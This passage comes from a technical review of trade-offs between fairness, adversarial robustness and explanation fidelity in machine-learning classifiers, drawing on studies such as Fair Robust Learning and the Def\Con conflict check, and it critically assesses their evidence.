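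These experiments have the same limitation as the theorem. The groups in CIFAR-10 and FMNIST were the classes themselves. In the face experiments, the networks predicted ethnicity or age bracket, and these labels apparently also defined the groups. The results therefore provide little evidence about, for example, a hiring model that has to treat men and women equally.

The distance measurements are weaker evidence than the attacks. Distance to the boundary is hard to compute for a deep network, so the researchers instead used the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities. This difference also shrinks when a network becomes less confident, even if the boundary stays where it is.

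They also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training, which could improve both fairness and robustness. A larger training budget made the networks more robust at every value of λ they tried, but it greatly increased errors on unaltered images.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

The proposed remedy is to replace the usual loss with the ramp loss,

min(1, max(0, 1 − margin))

where the margin is negative for a misclassified example. The usual logistic loss keeps growing as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary, and is about 5 at a margin of −5. The ramp loss never exceeds 1. With an unbounded loss, a few extreme examples can dominate a group's average, so a penalty on differences between groups may move the boundary a long way to compensate for them. The cap prevents this.

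Tran and colleagues report that the ramp loss made networks both fairer and more robust than the standard loss in most comparisons. They show the gains only in graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The ramp loss can't remove the conflict between fairness and robustness in the theorem, because the theorem already counts every mistake equally, however far it is from the boundary.

### Unequal effects of adversarial training

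The two-class model also explains how adversarial training can make a model less fair. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues analysed nearly the same model and proved that adversarial training raises the error of the spread-out class and lowers the error of the compact one. In the table above, the spread-out class's error rises from 35.2% to 38.1% and the compact class's falls from 10.8% to 8.2%, while the average stays at about 23%.

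At the most accurate cut-off, the two classes are equally dense. Density rises faster towards the mean of the compact class than towards the mean of the other class, so an attack can push more of the compact class's members across the cut-off. Adversarial training reduces total errors under attack by moving the cut-off away from the compact class, but this increases errors in the other class, which was already harder to classify.

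Xu and colleagues found large differences between classes when they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255:

| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
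| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least robustness. However, the error on unaltered images roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the relative increase was no larger for the hard class. Much of the wider gap could come from lower accuracy overall. An ordinary network with the same average error of 15.5% would have been a useful control. The theory shows that adversarial training can have an additional effect on hard classes, but not how much of the gap in these networks comes from that effect.

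*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that adversarial training with a larger budget widens the gap between classes in accuracy under attack. Researchers are still studying how to measure such gaps, and *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a certified evaluation of robustness for each class.

### Separate weights and budgets for each class

To reduce the gaps, Xu and colleagues divide a class's error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that the attack overturns. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats three steps:

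1. Measure both kinds of error for each class on validation images.
2. If a class has many more ordinary mistakes than average, give those mistakes more weight in training.
3. If an attack overturns too many of its correct answers, increase the attack budget that training uses for that class, up to 16/255.

The larger budget is necessary because extra weight alone did not work. When the researchers gave more weight to overturned answers for pictures of deer, the attack overturned fewer of them, but ordinary mistakes increased. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, with 5 points as the permitted excess over the average. (The paper's figures for its worst class differ by a point between tables.)

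| Training | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Extra weight only | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Extra weight and larger budgets | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The full method made the classes more equal and the network more robust on average, but raised error on unaltered images by 1.5 points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, all four error rates fell. Fairness between classes therefore doesn't have to reduce robustness when a network is trained for both. However, some of the average gain in robustness probably comes from the larger budgets rather than from fairness, and even the improved network misclassified more than two-thirds of the images in its worst class under attack.

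### How often the trade-off appears

In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked for the trade-off across 12 fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient reduction. They applied the methods to small neural networks at varying strengths and used an algorithm to infer which of 46 quantities influenced which others. They counted a trade-off when a method improved one measure and worsened another.

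The detailed results cover credit decisions about 1,000 people in Germany, with sex or age as the sensitive attribute. For each pair of a fairness measure and a robustness measure, between zero and five of the 12 methods produced a trade-off. Some of the robustness measures concern a different threat, that an attacker could find out who was in the training data. For the two adversarial attacks alone, trade-offs appeared in 46 of the 264 listed combinations, or 17%. Three of the methods only adjust finished predictions, which makes them difficult to attack in the usual way. Without those three, the share could be as high as 23%.

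The trade-off is fairly uncommon by these counts, though Ji and colleagues call it "inevitable". The counts also include cases where a fairness method made the model less fair and more robust.

The most frequent causes of trade-offs between fairness and robustness were the network's accuracy on its training data, the gap between groups in true and false positive rates on those data, and the network's width. Width mattered more than it did in trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Ji and colleagues link this difference to the network's capacity to learn and its tendency to overfit. Part of the effect may therefore come from how closely the network fits its data rather than from fairness itself.

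### Attacks that target fairness

An attacker may also want to make a model unfair rather than inaccurate. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) describes an attack that raises the scores of the group with more positive predictions and lowers those of the other group. On a model that predicts gender from CelebA photographs, the attack widened the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. A model that appears fair on unaltered data can therefore become very unfair under attack.

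This attack sometimes moves a score in the same direction as an ordinary attack. Both lower the score of a creditworthy applicant from the disadvantaged group and raise the score of an applicant from the advantaged group who would default. For everyone else, they move the score in opposite directions, and Chai and Wang prove only that robustness to one attack limits the effect of the other. This limit is looser when people in the two groups have less similar features.

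In tests on four datasets, fairness methods did not protect ordinary networks from the fairness attack. Adversarial training with only ordinary attacks helped, and adding a fairness method helped more. Training against the fairness attack also protected accuracy on census data. In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) again found that seemingly fair models can develop large disparities under imperceptible changes to their inputs.

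In a recent experiment by Rivas and Frank, attacking the accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression on census data also increased its demographic parity gap from 19.0 to 23.9 points. After adversarial training, the gap was still 18.5 points on unaltered data, but it grew only to 19.2 under attack.

### A fairness budget for robust training

To reduce the disparity itself, Rivas and Frank added a constraint to adversarial training that limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities to τ. A τ of 0.015 permits a difference of about 12 percentage points. The algorithm raises the penalty whenever the model exceeds the limit. The table shows the effect on the logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, and attack success is the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns.

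| Measure | Adversarial training | With fairness limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, unaltered data | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Attack success, everyone | 2.37% | 1.94% |
| Attack success, men | 3.33% | 2.41% |
| Attack success, women | 0.69% | 1.10% |

The fairer model was less accurate but no easier to attack overall. Men's predictions became harder to overturn and women's became easier, though women's were still harder to overturn than men's. With the strictest limit, τ = 0.005, attack success fell further, to 1.74%, but balanced accuracy on unaltered data was only 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of robustness when accuracy is this low, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would be impossible to attack.

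The limit also affected another fairness criterion. Before the correction, the model identified 58% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women. Afterwards it identified 42% and 45%, so most of the improvement in parity came from treating men worse. The strictest limit produced a gap of about 18 points in women's favour.

Rivas and Frank tested the fairness constraint only in combination with adversarial training. Their results show that a fairness constraint need not undo the benefits of adversarial training, but they don't show how the constraint affects a model trained normally.

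### What decides who becomes easier to attack

The density of people around the boundary explains both the theorem and the census results. Suppose a selective bank approves only applicants who score above 1. Scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.25 and −0.25. The bank approves 23% of the first group and 11% of the second. It could approve 16% of each by using cut-offs of 1.25 and 0.75. If an attacker can change scores by 0.1, the share of decisions within reach changes as follows:

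| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Lower-scoring | 3.7% | 4.8% |

The average hardly changes. The higher-scoring group becomes safer because its cut-off moves further from its mean, where most of its members are, while the lower-scoring group becomes easier to attack because its cut-off moves closer to its mean. Rivas and Frank found this pattern for men and women. It also fits the warning in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that fairness interventions can make the groups they are meant to help more vulnerable. Tran and colleagues' model gives the opposite result because the correction moves the boundary away from the disadvantaged class and into the dense middle of the other.

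A correction can also change how strongly the score responds to each input. When the bank in the earlier loan example dropped postcode, the decision on the applicant became harder to attack in ℓ∞ and easier in ℓ2, although the cut-off stayed at 0.

The evidence that fairness increases vulnerability is therefore good only for image networks trained to be equally accurate on every class, especially those trained without adversarial examples. For decisions about people, where the protected groups are not the classes being predicted, the evidence is thinner and does not show a general loss of robustness. A developer can check a particular model by attacking it with and without the fairness constraint and counting the decisions that the attacks change. These should be counted separately for each group, because an average could hide a shift of risk from one group to another.

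### Poisoned training data

The trade-off looks harder to avoid when the attacker poisons the training data by adding harmful examples. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) studied methods that improve accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate by giving more influence to examples that are hard to learn. These methods can't distinguish legitimate examples from a small minority from poisoned ones, so they amplify both. Defences that remove suspicious examples also remove legitimate minority examples.

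The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments by Chang and colleagues in which poisoning the training data sharply reduced the accuracy of models with fairness constraints. A method that protects a small group has to let a few examples strongly affect the model, and an attacker can supply such examples. Adversarial training is not designed to prevent this, because it prepares a model for inputs altered after training and assumes that the training data are sound.

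## Which protections can be combined in one model

A bank may need one credit model that resists manipulation, treats groups fairly and gives applicants accurate reasons. Even if a developer can achieve any two of these properties together, they may not be able to achieve all three, because a step taken for one may undo a step taken for another.

### Four types of model on eight datasets

Few studies have measured all three properties in the same models. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) compared four types of model on eight datasets about people, such as mortgage applicants and patients. They measured the fidelity of LIME's explanations by how well its scores correlated with each feature's effect on the model's confidence. They measured adversarial robustness by the average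 size of the smallest change an attack used to reverse a decision.

| Model type | Accuracy | Fidelity of LIME | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Usually best | Often among the two worst | High |
| Random forest | Good | Usually second best | High |
| Logistic regression | Often poor | Usually best | Low |
| Neural network | Often poor | Usually worst | Low, often the worst |

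No type of model did well on everything. Some of the differences may come from the tests. LIME fits linear models, which favours logistic regression. The attack can only show that a change of a certain size is enough to alter a prediction, so a model also looks robust if the attack misses smaller changes that would also work. This may happen with tree models, because their step-like boundaries can be hard to search.

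Fairness depended on the dataset. For mortgages, logistic regression approved Black applicants at a quarter of the rate for white applicants, while gradient boosting approved them at 95% of the rate. Gradient boosting may have looked fair because it rejected hardly anyone. Lenders had approved 93.6% of these applications, and gradient boosting typically had poor balanced accuracy. A model that approved everyone would approve both groups at the same rate.

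Singh and colleagues also retrained every model after reweighing the data, a fairness method that gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

share expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual share

In the mortgage data, reweighing counts an approved Black applicant about 1.09 times and a refused one about 0.45 times. It substantially reduced unfairness in all cases. Fidelity changed little overall but often fell for neural networks. Robustness tended to fall, sometimes markedly. This suggests that improving fairness can make decisions about people easier to attack, which the image experiments could not show. The evidence is weak because each run attacked only 20 records and the paper gives the results only as graphs.

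A newer comparison concerns a different kind of robustness. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that trade-offs arise because each property requires a model to ignore different changes. For example, fairness requires a model to ignore changes in the sensitive attribute, but it can become more accurate by using any correlation that helps prediction. They propose to model which features cause which, so that developers can block only the unacceptable influences.

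In one simulation, a fully causal model scored best on four of five measures, and a partly causal model scored best on the fifth, robustness. The simulation measured robustness to a change in the population, not to an attack. The data were also artificial, so the researchers knew the causal relationships, which a bank usually does not.

### Predicting side effects from memorization

Testing every combination of protections takes a lot of work. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) therefore proposes a way to predict side effects. It conjectures that most side effects come from overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorizes a record when it gets that record right only because it trained on it. If models trained with a record classify it correctly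 95% of the time and models trained without it do so 40% of the time, the record's memorization score is the difference, 0.55.

The framework lists factors that influence overfitting and memorization, including the number of input features, the model's capacity, the curvature of the loss and the distance from training records to the decision boundary. For each protection, an arrow shows whether it raises or lowers a factor. For each risk, a second arrow shows whether the risk rises or falls as that factor increases. The protection should increase the risk if the two arrows point the same way and reduce it if they point in opposite directions.

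For example, fairness training reduces the distance to the decision boundary, so under the framework it should make attacks easier. Tran and colleagues found that it does, but their results don't confirm the framework, because its arrow for fairness comes from the same work.

A prediction about data reconstruction, an attack that recovers a person's features from the model's output, was a better test because nobody had studied it:

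1. Fairness training makes the outputs for different groups harder to tell apart.
2. Reconstruction is easier when those outputs are easy to tell apart.
3. The arrows point in opposite directions, so fairness training should make reconstruction harder.
4. Reconstruction is already hard when there are many features, so the benefit should appear only when there are few.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tested this on census data with a neural network that predicts high income, and the results matched both parts of the prediction. With ten features, fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 features, the error was 0.93 either way, and with 30, fairness training lowered it from 0.95 to 0.94.

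The reason is less certain. With ten features, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%, and about three-quarters of people in such census data are low earners, so the fair model may have given nearly everyone the same answer. Such outputs reveal little about anyone, whatever their group. An unconstrained model with equally uninformative outputs would have been a useful control.

The framework is less helpful for the three properties in this report. Its only factor linking adversarial training to discrimination is how many rare classes the data contain. Applied mechanically, the framework predicts that adversarial training reduces discrimination, but the studies in the survey found that it increases differences in accuracy between classes. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan acknowledge this gap and explain that a rare class is not the same as a minority group. The framework lists no common factor for explanations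 and adversarial attacks, although explanations can help an attacker by revealing the model's gradients.

The framework also treats explanations only as a protection, with no entry for explanations that become less accurate when another protection is added. It therefore can't predict how fairness or adversarial training affects fidelity, even though one of its factors, curvature, also affects the stability of explanations.

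### Def\Con, a check for conflicts

Def\Con predicts whether two protections will still work when a developer applies both. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, designed it for existing methods that the developer does not want to modify. It considers where each protection acts: on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model. For a first protection followed by a second, the procedure is:

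1. If both act at the same stage, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. If the second protection changes the whole model or the whole dataset, it will probably override the first, so they conflict. If it changes only a few records or predictions, or nothing, they are compatible.
3. If the first protection does not rely on a weakness in the model, they are compatible. If it does, go to step 4.
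4. If the second protection removes that weakness, they conflict. Otherwise, they are compatible.

Watermarking shows why steps 3 and 4 are necessary. An owner can train a model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small white patch, and later use the patch to recognise stolen copies. The model must learn this hidden trigger, but adversarial training suppresses such triggers. Def\Con therefore predicts a conflict between watermarking and adversarial training, which earlier experiments had found.

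Fairness training and adversarial training both change the whole model during training, so step 2 of Def\Con classifies them as conflicting. Explanations are generated after training and don't change the model, so Def\Con classifies them as compatible with either method.

A conflict here means only that applying one method after the other will probably fail, so a model may still be both fair and robust. The paper's survey lists ten studies that deal with both goals in a single training objective, and Rivas and Frank also took this approach on census data.

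### How accurate the predictions were

Def\Con gave the correct result for seven of eight combinations that other researchers had already tested. This is a weak test, because Duddu, Zhang and Asokan used earlier work to refine the procedure. They then tested 30 new pairs on FMNIST and UTKFace, and Def\Con's result was correct for 27.

The second result is better evidence, but predicting "compatible" for all 30 pairs would have been right 22 times. Def\Con identified five of the eight conflicting pairs. Later adjustments to the settings removed one of the three conflicts it had missed.

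Nine of the 27 correct predictions were about explanations. For these, Def\Con's steps could only lead to "compatible", because an explanation that comes last changes nothing and removes no weakness.

One of the conflicts Def\Con missed was between adversarial training and later pruning, which deletes parts of a finished network to remove hidden triggers. Pruning cut accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on FMNIST and from 37.4% to 0% on UTKFace. Def\Con missed this conflict because it checks whether one protection overrides another only when both act at the same stage. Any later change to the whole model could cause the same problem.

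Def\Con also missed a conflict between fairness training and fingerprinting applied afterwards. Fingerprinting identifies stolen models by how far data lie from the decision boundary, and Duddu, Zhang and Asokan suspect that fairness training moved the boundary too much. The earlier framework includes distance to the boundary as a factor but Def\Con does not, so using the two together might catch more conflicts.

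### What "effective" means for an explanation

A combination counts as effective if each protection works about as well as it does alone. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan measured robustness by accuracy under attack and fairness by the equalized odds gap. These are reasonable choices, but their measure for explanations is much weaker.

They explained predictions with DeepLift, whose attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a blank one. The error score, called the convergence delta, measures how far their sum is from that difference. For the loan applicant who scored 0.8, the correct attributions of 0.6 for income and 0.2 for postcode have an error of 0. Swapping the two figures would make the explanation false, but the error would still be 0.

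| Combination | Def\Con's prediction | Explanation error, FMNIST | Explanation error, UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | – | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training, then explanations | Compatible | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Fairness training, then explanations | Compatible | Not tested | 0.16 |
| Adversarial and fairness training | Conflict | Not tested | Not tested |

On FMNIST, adversarial training nearly doubled the error, while runs varied by only 0.01 to 0.03. Under the paper's stated rule, a pair conflicts if any measure on either dataset is worse than when the protection is used alone. This pair seems to conflict by that rule, but the paper counts it as compatible. Counting it as a conflict would reduce the number of correct predictions from 27 to 26.

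The large improvements on UTKFace are also hard to interpret. Halving all of a model's outputs would halve the error, and robust networks tend to have less confident outputs. Watermarking the training images with a white patch reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.02, and there is no obvious reason why that should make explanations more accurate.

An explanation that changed because the model changed can pass this test, as it should, but a false explanation can pass too. The tests therefore show that DeepLift's attributions still roughly add up after fairness or adversarial training, but not that they remain faithful to the model. The removal tests on image classifiers give better evidence about whether explanations remain faithful after adversarial training.

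Duddu, Zhang and Asokan predicted how fairness and adversarial training affect each other but did not test it. They left out this pair and nine others because both methods in each pair act during training. They also checked the two explanation pairs on census data and report that the results agreed with Def\Con, but give no figures.

### Three protections at once

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan also tested six combinations of three protections, chosen from pairs that already worked. Aalto SSG's summary *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) describes this as the first demonstration that three can be combined effectively. None of the six combined adversarial training, fairness training and explanations, and Def\Con would predict a conflict among these because two of them conflict.

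The closest tests each included two of them:

- **Adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the model's answers.** On FMNIST, accuracy under attack was 79.4%, about as good as with adversarial training alone. The explanation error was 0.96, eight times the figure for explanations alone, yet the paper presents the combination as effective.
- **Fairness training, pruning and explanations.** On UTKFace, the equalized odds gap was 8.1 points, compared with 10.9 for fairness training alone, but accuracy was only 69.4%.
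- **A watermark in the data, fairness training and explanations.** The equalized odds gap on UTKFace was exactly 0 in all five runs, with 77.5% accuracy. A gap of exactly 0 is very unusual unless a model gives everyone the same answer, so this result needs checking.

A developer could avoid the predicted conflict by making the model fairer after training instead of during it. Def\Con would predict no conflict if a bank trained a model against attacks, then adjusted the cut-off for each group, and finally explained the model. Nobody tested this version, because the adjustment method that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tried did not work on their image datasets. They expect such adjustments to behave like pruning, which is a reason for caution.

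This version also leaves the explanations incomplete. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, an earlier version of *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that adjusting predictions afterwards can separate a model's internal decision-making from the decisions people receive. Suppose the bank uses a cut-off of 1.25 for one group and 0.75 for the other. Two applicants with the same income and postcode both score 0.8, with attributions of 0.6 and 0.2. The bank refuses one and approves the other because they belong to different groups, but neither explanation mentions this. The attributions accurately explain the score but not the whole decision, so the bank would also have to explain the cut-offs.

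A direct test of all three protections would need four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, a fair one, a robust one and one trained for both. Researchers could attack each version, measure its fairness and run a removal test on its explanations, separately for each group. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide an open-source library that covers part of this, with adversarial attacks, adversarial training, a fairness method and several fairness measures. They note that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind side effects is still missing. Their library has no measure of explanation quality, so researchers would have to add the removal test.
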